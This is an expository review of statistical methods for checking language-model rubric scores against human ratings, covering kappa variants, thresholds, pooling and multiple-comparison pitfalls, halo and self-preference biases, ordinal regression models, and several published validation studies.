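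The label can also depend on the coefficient. De Raadt and colleagues give two observers' ratings of the same teacher on 35 four-level items. Cohen's kappa is 0.61, kappa with linear weights (based on the gap between ratings rather than its square) is 0.68, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.77, the consistency ICC is 0.81 and Pearson's correlation is 0.83. Agreement could therefore be called barely "substantial" or "almost perfect".

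Applying the bands to AC1 makes this worse. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same disorder, so their agreement was "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the coefficient. Vach and Gerke conclude that the bands shouldn't be used with AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of radiology research.

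Stadler and colleagues used AC1 and AC2 anyway, but warned that both tend to be higher than Cohen's kappa. Their best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.85, which is "almost perfect" agreement, although it matched the experts' score only 77% of the time on criteria with just two or three levels. They chose these coefficients because most of the summaries were factually correct, which made the scores lopsided. AC1 gives its most favorable values when scores are lopsided. They also published the weighted kappas for comparison.

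### Thresholds in automated essay scoring

Testing organisations need a rule for deciding when a scoring program is good enough. The usual ones come from a 2012 paper by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation. As Casabianca and colleagues, who work there too, summarise them, there are three conditions:

- Quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
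- Kappa between the program and a person should be less than 0.10 below kappa between two people.
- The difference between the average automated and human scores should be less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that a program at that level accounts for roughly half the variance in human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. This reasoning holds for a correlation but not for kappa. Model B has a kappa of 0.71 but accounts for all the variance, because its scores differ from the annotator's only by a constant.

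The "half" also depends partly on the annotators. If two annotators correlate at 0.50, random errors in the human scores would keep even a program that perfectly predicted the average of many annotators from correlating with one of them at more than $\sqrt{0.50}$, or 0.71. A threshold of 0.70 would then require nearly perfect predictions. If annotators correlate at 0.90, the maximum is 0.95 and the same threshold is fairly lenient.

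The condition about human agreement partly corrects for this, and it is better justified, because a program that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other could plausibly replace one of them. But the condition is easier to meet when careless annotators agree less with each other. Model B fails the condition about averages because its average is 0.91 standard deviations too high. None of the three conditions is designed to catch Model D, which easily meets the first and third.

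The way a researcher combines human ratings can determine whether a scoring program passes the threshold for agreement. Doewes and colleagues trained scoring programs on a public collection of essays, most of which had scores from two raters. For one essay question, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.68, a fail, when the final human score was the higher of the two ratings or their average, but 0.70, a pass, when it was their sum. They attribute this to the wider scale of the sums. But doubling every score leaves quadratic weighted kappa unchanged, so a sum should do no better than an average unless the researcher rounds the average to a whole number, which discards information. Unweighted kappa fell from 0.52 with the higher rating to 0.32 with the sum, because exact matches are rarer on a longer scale.

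Casabianca and colleagues explore a different measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M - T)^2]}{\mathrm{var}(T)}.$$

$M$ is the automated score and $T$ is the "true" human score, the average a response would get from many raters. PRMSE is 1 if the program predicts this average perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every response the overall mean. Unlike kappa, PRMSE isn't limited by the errors of individual raters, but estimating it requires a second human score for at least some responses. The two measures can differ widely. On one test item, kappa was 0.86 and the average human and automated scores were almost identical, which would normally be enough to approve the program, but PRMSE was only 0.25.

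PRMSE had no accepted threshold, so Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by testing how worse automated scores would affect test-takers' final results. They took the automated scores for one writing item in an English test and gradually weakened their correlation with human scores, shifted their average or changed their spread, recalculating the final results after each change. The same fault matters more when the item makes up a larger part of the test, so their guidelines depend on the test's length, as well as its stakes. A researcher could do the same for a rubric by adding errors to the human scores until the decisions based on them became unacceptable, then requiring the model to do better than that.

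## What a criterion-by-criterion comparison reveals and hides

The statistics so far compare one set of human scores with one set of model scores, but a rubric with eight criteria produces eight comparisons. Researchers can average the criteria into a total, pool all the scores, or analyse each criterion separately. Averaging can hide a large bias, and pooling can produce a high correlation even when human and model scores are uncorrelated within each criterion. Separate analyses avoid both problems, but they can miss a small bias shared by all the criteria, and they produce more false positives.

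### Biases that cancel out

Suppose a model and an annotator score the same replies from a health chatbot on four criteria. On average, the model scores empathy 0.8 points higher than the annotator does, accuracy 0.8 lower, clarity 0.1 higher and relevance 0.1 lower. The average difference is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.8 + 0.1 - 0.1}{4} = 0.$$

A researcher who averages the four criteria for each reply and then runs a paired t-test has no true difference to find, however many replies there are. With enough replies, an equivalence test will show that any bias in the average is negligible. That conclusion holds only for the average. If replies need a 4 for accuracy to pass, the model will fail many that the annotator would pass. A developer who reads the model's criterion scores may also try to improve the chatbot's accuracy when its empathy needs the work.

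The cancellation also depends on the weights. If accuracy counted double, the same model would be 0.16 points too harsh overall.

Averaging the absolute differences across criteria stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out, and gives 0.45 here. Chance differences no longer cancel out either, so this average is never zero in practice. With 50 replies and a standard deviation of 1, a model with no bias on any criterion would still average about 0.11.

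Offsets that differ by criterion can also look like differences in skill. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the automated raters' accuracy fell furthest below a human rater's on the criteria they scored most harshly. This link disappeared once the researchers corrected the level of the scores on each criterion, so the raters may have been harsher on those criteria without being worse at judging them.

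### High correlations from pooled scores

Pooling puts the scores for all criteria into one list, so 100 replies scored on two criteria give 200 pairs of scores. Suppose that on factual detail both raters give three-quarters of the replies a 2, an eighth a 1 and an eighth a 3. On politeness, both give three-quarters a 4, an eighth a 3 and an eighth a 5. Suppose also that the two raters' scores are unrelated within each criterion.

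Each rater's scores then have means of 2 and 4 on the two criteria and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each, which is a variance of 0.25. In the pooled list, the criterion means lie one point either side of the overall mean of 3. This adds 1 to each rater's variance, and also 1 to the covariance, because both raters score politeness higher. The pooled correlation is

$$r = \frac{0 + 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.8.$$

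Quadratic weighted kappa is also 0.8, because the two raters have the same average and spread. A researcher could report strong agreement for a model that scores replies at random around each criterion's usual level.

Pooling scores across criteria can also hide agreement. Suppose the annotator's means on two criteria are 2 and 4 and the model's are 4 and 2. Within each criterion, both sets of scores have a variance of 0.25 and correlate perfectly. The pooled correlation is then (0.25 − 1)/1.25, or −0.6. The model is seriously biased on both criteria, but on each one it orders the replies exactly as the annotator does.

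The simple solution is to calculate the coefficient for each criterion and then average the results, which gives 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Sunkavalli and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* both average quadratic weighted kappas this way. The separate values still belong in the paper, because an average of 0.6 could include a criterion at 0.1.

### A small bias on every criterion

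Suppose a model is 0.2 points too generous on each of eight criteria. If each observed difference equals the true one, then with 50 responses and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of a non-significant difference, t is about 1.4 and p about 0.16 on every criterion. A table of the eight tests would show no significant result, and a careless reader would conclude the model has no bias.

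Averaging the eight differences for each response before testing can reveal the bias. How much this helps depends on the correlation $r$ between the differences on different criteria, because the variance of an average of $k$ differences, each with a variance of 1, is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}.$$

If the differences are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.35, and t rises to 4. If they are perfectly correlated, the other seven criteria add no information, and t stays at 1.4. With a correlation of 0.3, t is about 2.3.

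Running one t-test on all 400 differences gives t = 4 whatever the correlation is, because the test treats the eight differences for one response as if they came from eight separate responses. Stacking several annotators' scores is the same mistake.

In real data, the eight observed differences would vary around 0.2. Each test has slightly less than a 30% chance of detecting a bias of that size, so on average two or three of the eight would be significant. The paper might then report that the model is biased on, say, empathy and tone, and try to explain what sets these criteria apart, even though the true bias is the same on all eight.

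A significant result on one criterion and a non-significant result on another don't show that the biases differ. If the observed bias is 0.3 for empathy (p = 0.04) and 0.2 for accuracy (p = 0.16), the gap between them is 0.1. Its standard error is 0.2 if the two sets of differences are independent, so t is 0.5. A researcher who wants to claim that the bias depends on the criterion has to test that gap directly.

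### False alarms and how to limit them

Separate tests can also find biases that don't exist. If a model has no bias on any of eight criteria and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34.$$

With three models there are 24 tests, and the chance is 71%. It is lower if the differences on the criteria are positively correlated.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with eight tests a p-value must be at most 0.00625 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among all the tests at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real biases. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on. At the first p-value above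 its limit, the researcher stops and declares only the earlier ones significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a more lenient aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. With $m$ tests, the limit for the $i$-th smallest p-value is $0.05\,i/m$. The researcher finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and declares that one and all the smaller ones significant. In an invented example with eight criteria, the limits are:

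| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six results are significant without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. The third-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit but is still significant because the fifth-smallest is within its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which is usually a reasonable assumption for criteria on one rubric.

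Correcting for multiple comparisons can substantially change how many differences are significant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made 27 accuracy comparisons between three language models and Jev, a cheaper model that picks from fixed answers without writing text. Eight differences were significant before Holm's correction and four after.

Any correction for multiple comparisons also makes it more likely that real biases will be missed, which is usually the more serious mistake in a validation study. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore seems better for deciding which criteria to investigate, and Holm for a paper that claims a bias on a particular criterion. Either way, readers need the estimate and confidence interval for every criterion, including the non-significant ones.

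A claim that a model has no important bias on any of the eight criteria requires all eight equivalence tests to show that the bias is within a margin. Because all eight tests must be significant, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. However, if each test has an 80% chance of succeeding and the tests are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is only 17%.

### What one criterion's average can conceal

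A criterion's mean difference is an average over responses, so biases can cancel within a criterion too. A common cause is compression, in which a model scores poor responses too high and good ones too low, as Model D did. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites several earlier reports that language models avoid the ends of the scale. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found compressed scores on subjective rubrics.

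Compression is easy to overstate. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. But an essay may be in the weakest fifth partly because its human score happened to be too low, in which case almost any other rater would score it higher. This effect, regression to the mean, produces the same pattern without any compression.

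To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's score and compared the models with the other rater. In two of the four collections, all eleven models still showed compression. A third collection showed none, and in the fourth the models spread the scores too far apart. Researchers therefore have to check for compression on their own rubric before they correct scores with a single offset.

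The way a study combines human ratings can also create or remove a measured bias. In one collection of essays by English learners in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. One automated rater was 0.46 levels too harsh compared with the rounded-up labels, 0.23 levels too harsh compared with the unrounded averages, and almost unbiased compared with labels rounded down.

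A bias can also depend on who wrote the response. Suppose a model scores replies from four chatbots, one of which runs on the same model. It scores that chatbot's replies 0.3 points too high and the other three chatbots' 0.1 points too low. If each chatbot wrote the same number of replies, the mean difference is zero, but the chatbot that shares its model has an unearned lead of 0.4 points over the others.

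To measure this kind of favouritism, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 responses from nine language models and had both trained annotators and the same nine models score them on six criteria. Their regression predicts the score that model $j$ gives on criterion $c$ and is, slightly simplified,

$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j\,(\text{human score}) + \gamma_j\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_c + \text{error}.$$

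The terms in square brackets are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. $\delta_j$ accounts for a model that scores every response generously, and the human score accounts for real differences in quality, so $\gamma_j$ measures how much extra a model gives its own responses. Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while the smaller of the two Llama models marked its own down. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between the chatbots. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-bias.

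The regression includes a separate level for each criterion ($\eta_c$) but only one self-bias per model, so it averages self-bias over the criteria. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted it to each criterion separately, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had their largest positive self-bias on logical correctness, and Mistral Large on faithfulness to the source. The small Llama model had its most negative self-bias on faithfulness. They warn that results combined across criteria may not represent how a model behaves.

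Noise in the human scores is a weakness of this design. If a model writes better responses but the human scores only partly reflect this, some of the credit it deserves will appear as self-bias in the regression. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk but got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from other models.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response affects their score on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in ratings of people. A response that sounds warm and confident may also get a higher score for accuracy, so the criterion scores correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do.

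A high correlation between criteria is an obvious sign of a halo effect but doesn't prove one, because good responses are often good in several ways. Suppose the true qualities on two criteria each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. If a rater adds an overall impression with a variance of 0.5 to both scores, independently of the true qualities, the correlation rises to (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. A rater with no halo effect would produce the same correlation if the true qualities correlated at 0.67.

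Sunkavalli therefore looked at correlations between residuals. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a rater's residuals for the same essay tend to be all positive or all negative, something besides the essay's estimated quality is raising or lowering the scores together.

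On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for the language models, with individual models between 0.15 and 0.49. For trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one collection of English essays and 0.26 on another. This made the models look somewhat worse than people, but the essays and criteria were different. Sunkavalli then had the models score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed the models and humans together. This time the models had lower correlations than the human raters. On one collection, the models' median was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

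The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, so their halo values rose only because the second analysis included the models. A likely reason is that eleven of the thirteen raters were now models, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the models' ratings. A person who rated an essay higher than the models did would then get positive residuals on every trait, which looks like a halo even if the person's judgment is sound. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models have more halo than people, which seems right.

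Validating a model one criterion at a time can miss a halo effect, in which a general impression of a reply influences its score on every criterion. Suppose an annotator's scores for accuracy and empathy have the same spread and correlate at 0.6. A model that gives each reply the average of those two scores on both criteria will correlate with the annotator at 0.89 on each. Despite these high correlations, the model's two scores are always equal, so they can never show that a reply is accurate but cold. To check for this problem, a researcher can subtract the empathy score from the accuracy score for each reply and see whether the model's differences correlate with the annotator's.

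Sending the model a separate request for each criterion may reduce the correlation between residuals. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, this lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

### The Skewed Score model

A single statistical model can estimate several of these effects together. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues use ordered logistic regression, which treats each score as a rough reading of a continuous quantity, $\phi$, that nobody observes. Cutpoints $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ divide this hidden scale into the levels of the rubric. The probability of a score of $j$ or lower is

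$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{score} \le j) = c_j - \phi, \qquad \phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X,$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. $X$ is +1 for the automated rater and −1 for the human, so the difference between them on the hidden scale is $2\beta_1$.

The data determine the cutpoints, so the steps on the rubric need not be equal. The model also allows for the limited length of the scale. If a 1-to-5 rubric has cutpoints at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $\beta_1$ is 0.5, a middling response ($\beta_0 = 0$) gets an average score of 2.70 from the annotator and 3.30 from the automated rater, a gap of 0.60 points. For a very good response ($\beta_0 = 3$), the averages are 4.40 and 4.73, and the gap shrinks to 0.33 because scores can't go above 5. A comparison of raw averages would suggest that the bias depends on quality, although the two raters are equally far apart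 on the hidden scale.

Dubois and colleagues add terms to $\phi$ to answer further questions. Adding a term for the chatbot that wrote the response lets the analysis compare chatbots and raters together. An interaction, a separate coefficient for each combination of rater and chatbot, shows whether a rater favours one chatbot. Interactions between raters and questions show whether raters disagree more on some questions. For pairwise comparisons, another term measures each rater's preference for longer responses.

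They fit the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each coefficient to produce a range of plausible values. They suggest treating raters as practically equivalent if the whole range for the rater coefficient is between about −0.18 and 0.18. These limits are a convention, so the earlier advice on choosing a margin still applies.

One of the simulated examples by Dubois and colleagues shows why a low agreement coefficient needs explaining. Several human and automated raters score the same answers, and Krippendorff's alpha is below zero. The fitted model shows that the human raters consistently score higher than the automated ones, with little sign that particular raters differ on particular questions. When Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from the model without the raters' average differences, alpha becomes much higher, so most of the disagreement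 came from constant differences in how high the raters score.

The arithmetic is easy to check for two raters and the version of alpha that uses squared distances. If both raters' scores have a variance of 1, their covariance is $s$ and their averages differ by $d$, then in a large sample

$$\alpha = \frac{2s - d^2/2}{2 + d^2/2}.$$

With a covariance of 0.5 and no shift, alpha is 0.5. A shift of two points lowers it to −0.25, although the raters order the responses exactly as before. The same shift lowers quadratic weighted kappa only to 0.17, and no shift can make kappa negative while the covariance is positive. Alpha can become negative because its measure of expected disagreement pools the two raters' scores.

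The basic Skewed Score model has no term for the individual response, so it doesn't use the pairing when a human and a model score the same responses. It also gives all raters the same cutpoints, so it can't describe a model rater that avoids 1s and 5s.

### Adding a term for each criterion

Skewed Score has no term for criteria either. The following extension is not in Dubois and colleagues' paper, but it uses the same ingredients. For response $i$, criterion $c$ and rater $r$, let

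$$\operatorname{logit} P(x_{icr} \le j) = a_{cj} - \phi_{icr}, \qquad \phi_{icr} = \theta_{ic} + X_r\,(\beta + b_c + w_i),$$

$$b_c \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad w_i \sim N(0, \omega^2).$$

Here $X_r$ is ½ for the language model and −½ for the annotator, $\theta_{ic}$ is the quality of response $i$ on criterion $c$, and each criterion has its own cutpoints $a_{cj}$. The overall bias is $\beta$, and the bias on criterion $c$ is $\beta + b_c$. The spread of the $b_c$, $\tau$, measures how much the bias depends on the criterion. The term $w_i$ allows the language model to rate one response more generously on every criterion at once, as a halo effect would. Without $w_i$, the analysis would treat eight criteria as independent evidence and understate the uncertainty.

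Drawing the $b_c$ from a common distribution produces partial pooling, in which each criterion's estimate moves towards the overall bias. It moves further when the data for the criterion are noisy or the criteria seem alike. In points on the rubric, the approximate share of a criterion's departure that remains is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}.$$

With 50 responses and a standard deviation of 1, SE² is 0.02. Suppose the average bias is 0.2 and one criterion has an observed bias of 0.5. If $\tau$ is 0.1, a third of the criterion's departure from the average remains, and the estimate becomes 0.3. If $\tau$ is 0.3, the estimate is about 0.45. In the earlier example, the overall bias is zero, but the criteria's biases of 0.8, −0.8, 0.1 and −0.1 differ so much that 0.8 would shrink only to about 0.75, and the large biases would stay visible.

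Partial pooling deals with false alarms by shrinking uncertain estimates instead of requiring smaller p-values. But four or eight criteria provide little information about $\tau$, so the choice of prior will matter. And if seven criteria are alike and one really differs, the method will understate that difference.

One precedent for such a term is *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), which estimated how each rater's scoring changed from one classroom scenario to another. The language model was the most lenient rater on both tasks, and on one task the human raters varied more between scenarios than the automated raters did.

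Many analyses leave out the interaction. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, usually predicts a score by adding together terms for the quality of the work, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this approach relies on strong assumptions about raters and reviews versions that relax them.

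Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the additive version to ratings of 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, separately for eight human raters and 17 language models. They counted a case as hard for a group if the actual scores were further from the predictions than the median distance for that group. On consistency with the source article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people.

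The median split makes half of all cases hard in each group, so the gaps for the four criteria must average almost exactly zero. The result therefore shows on which criteria models have more trouble than people, but not whether they have more trouble overall. Some of the excess on consistency could come from models differing in how strictly they score that one criterion, since the additive model counts such differences as unexplained error. Cong and colleagues say that large residuals may reflect structure the additive model leaves out.

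### The Bridge model

A related model, Bridge, describes how one language model's scores depart from human scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, also use ordered logistic regression, but they give people and the language model separate cutpoints and link the two hidden scores by

$$Z^{\text{model}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X.$$

$X$ lists features of the response, such as its length, and $\gamma$ measures how much each feature shifts the model's score relative to a person's. The slope $\beta$ and the separate cutpoints can capture compression, which Skewed Score's shared cutpoints cannot. A constant bias appears only as a gap between the two sets of cutpoints. Skewed Score is better suited to several raters because it gives each rater its own coefficient.

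Neither hidden score can be observed, so the method starts from the probability that the language model assigns to each possible score. The researcher reads these probabilities directly from the model's output or estimates them by asking it many times. The researcher converts them into $Z^{\text{model}}$ and fits an ordered regression that predicts the human ratings from $Z^{\text{model}}$ and the features. Even without any features, this improved predictions of human ratings in tests with 20 to 320 human labels.

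Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to six language models and two public collections of responses, starting with 47 features. They corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg and is valid however the tests are related. For GPT-4.1 on one collection, seven of the 37 features or groups of features were significant at the 10% level before the correction and three after it. Bridge has no term for criteria, but a researcher could add the criterion as a feature, which would work much like the rater-by-criterion term above.

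The most consistent finding was that all six models gave longer responses lower scores than people did, in both collections. This contradicts the usual belief that language models favour long answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had found no length bias in either direction. Their models gave longer responses higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

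The two studies used different responses and models, but the direction of the regression may also matter. Suppose that longer responses tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, and that a language model has no length bias but makes random errors as large as the real differences in quality. Its score is then an imperfect guide to the human score, so length helps with the prediction, and a linear version of Bridge's regression would give length a positive weight. This would appear as a length penalty by the language model, with $\gamma$ at −0.67 instead of 0, because the formula linking the two hidden scores has no error term and the effect of the model's random errors ends up partly in $\gamma$.

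Spiliopoulou and colleagues predict the model's score from the human one, so errors in the human scores would push their estimate in the opposite direction, towards a preference for length. Some of the length penalty that Maia Polo and colleagues found may therefore be an artefact. Their robustness simulations could not have revealed this, because they used features unrelated to quality. Maia Polo and colleagues do caution that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. Lengthening responses without changing their quality would give a clearer answer, because length would no longer be a clue to quality.

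## Validation studies that pair human and model scores

Validation studies that report each criterion separately show how much a model's agreement with human raters can vary within a single rubric, and how much the conclusion depends on the statistic used.

### Order and level on eleven criteria

Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, wanted to know which of 22,701 human diseases most lack good treatment. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score every disease from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, with higher scores meaning greater need. The run took about an hour and cost about $120. To check the model, two medical experts independently scored 40 of the diseases on every criterion, and a third helped reconcile any difference larger than one point.

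Sharp and colleagues compared the model with the reconciled expert scores, using Spearman's correlation for order and the signed-rank test for bias:

| Criterion | Spearman's correlation | Mean difference (model minus experts) | Mean absolute error | Signed-rank p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.85 | +0.55 | 0.78 | 0.001 |
| Quality-adjusted life years lost | 0.82 | +0.75 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |
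| Administration route | 0.74 | −0.33 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Adverse events | 0.67 | +1.25 | 1.40 | below 0.001 |
| Commonality | 0.65 | +0.28 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Cost to patients | 0.65 | +0.80 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |
| Duration | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Robust supply | 0.23 | +0.69 | 1.16 | 0.004 |
| Administration frequency | 0.05 | +0.41 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Disease modification | 0.04 | −0.33 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
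| Regulatory barriers | −0.08 | +0.35 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

(The mean differences combine the published figures for two subsets of the diseases.)

Mortality and disease modification (whether current treatment changes the course of the disease) have the largest weights in the final score. On mortality, the test finds a significant bias, but the correlation is 0.85. The model ranks the diseases much as the experts do, and subtracting half a point would remove most of the bias. On disease modification, the test finds no significant bias, but the correlation is 0.04 (95% interval −0.30 to 0.36) and the average error is 1.4 points on a five-point scale. A reader who saw only the test results would therefore reject the model on mortality and accept it on disease modification. The published means, standard deviations and root mean squared errors imply a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.74 for mortality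 and slightly below zero for disease modification.

The two p-values are misleading partly because a paired test detects a bias more easily when the differences between model and expert scores are consistent. The standard deviation of these differences is about 1.0 for mortality and 1.7 for disease modification. If the model had followed the experts as closely on disease modification as on mortality, its bias of a third of a point would have been significant in a paired t-test, with p of about 0.04.

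A correlation alone can also mislead. On adverse events, the correlation between human and model scores is a respectable 0.67, but the model scores 1.25 points too high on average. A shortlist of diseases that the model scored 4 or more on this criterion would therefore be far too long.

Sharp and colleagues had refined the prompts on 30 of the diseases, aiming to bring the model's mean within one point of the experts' and its standard deviation within half a point. Every criterion met both targets except adverse events, where the means still differed by 1.4 points. The targets compare only means and standard deviations, so they can't detect a fault like Model A's. On ten diseases not used in the refinement, the disease modification criterion met both targets easily, with means of 3.3 for the experts and 3.0 for the model, and standard deviations of 1.16 and 1.15.

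The paper concludes that the scores are suitable for Every Cure's purposes, partly because no criterion combined a low correlation with a significant difference. But in its own results, robust supply and administration frequency had both. The paper also treats the non-significant result on disease modification as a sign that the scores are similar, although it acknowledges that the sample was too small to establish equivalence. A 90% interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.8 to 0.1, so the model's scores could well be half a point too low.

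Some evidence supports the weighted totals. Multiple system atrophy, which has only symptomatic treatments, scored 23.25, while Parkinson's disease, which has several approved treatments, scored 18.50. Such comparisons are encouraging, but the researchers chose them as illustrations.

### Errors that offset each other in a total

With 40 diseases, chance could account for some of the differences between criteria. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 1,423 published articles. Human reviewers had already scored each article on six criteria, including study design, sampling and data analysis, for a maximum total of 18. For 97% of the articles, two reviewers had scored independently and then reached a consensus. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the full texts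 using the same prompt.

The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, depending on the criterion and the model. Agreement was generally highest on study design and type of data, and lowest on sampling, data analysis and validity evidence (whether a study shows that its measuring instrument works). Human reviewers scored sampling higher than the models did, but scored validity evidence lower.

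These biases partly cancelled out in the totals. The human average was 11.79, and the averages for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were 11.65, 12.32 and 12.72. The intraclass correlations for the totals were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.65, which could lead a reader to think the three models are interchangeable and reasonably good on every criterion. Aldalou and colleagues warn against using the totals alone for this reason. They suggest that a model could act as second reviewer on the criteria where it matches people well, giving human reviewers more time for the others.

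The confidence interval for GPT-5's total runs from 0.66 to 0.72, as one might expect with 1,423 articles, but Gemini's runs from 0.35 to 0.79. The wider interval suggests a large gap between Gemini's average score and the person's. The usual interval for absolute agreement treats the person and the model as two raters drawn from a larger population. Two raters provide little information about how much average scores vary among raters in general, so the interval is wide when the gap between the two is large, and more articles would hardly narrow it.

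Gemini's scores also varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.75 against 2.00, and its Bland-Altman plot sloped downwards (p < 0.001). Aldalou and colleagues say that Gemini scored weak studies higher than people did and strong studies lower. The published means and standard deviations support only the first claim. They imply a trend line that reaches zero difference near 18, the top of the scale, so on average Gemini's scores moved closer to people's as quality rose but did not fall below them.

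### Ranking chatbots and ranking replies

Averaging over responses before comparing the raters can also produce high coefficients. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) collected ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking mental-health support. One reply came from the original human-derived dataset and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies.

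The automated raters gave higher average scores than the experts in 26 of the 28 combinations of rater and criterion. The bias was largest on empathy, at 0.58 to 0.82 points.

Before calculating intraclass correlations, Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages. Each coefficient therefore compares nine chatbot averages, not thousands of individual replies. The paper also gives mean squared errors, biases and standard deviations for the individual replies, from which the ordinary correlation can be worked out:

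| Criterion | Bias of the four raters | Consistency ICC, chatbot averages | Absolute-agreement ICC, chatbot averages | Correlation, individual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
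| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.52 |

On guidance, the automated raters could identify which chatbots gave better advice, because errors on single replies largely cancel out over 1,000 messages. They were much worse at identifying the better of two replies. They are therefore more useful to a developer choosing a chatbot than to a clinic screening replies before patients see them.

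For empathy, the models rank the chatbots in much the same order as the human raters but give inflated scores, so the consistency coefficients are high and the absolute-agreement coefficients are low. With only nine chatbots, even the ordering is uncertain. Claude's consistency coefficient is 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

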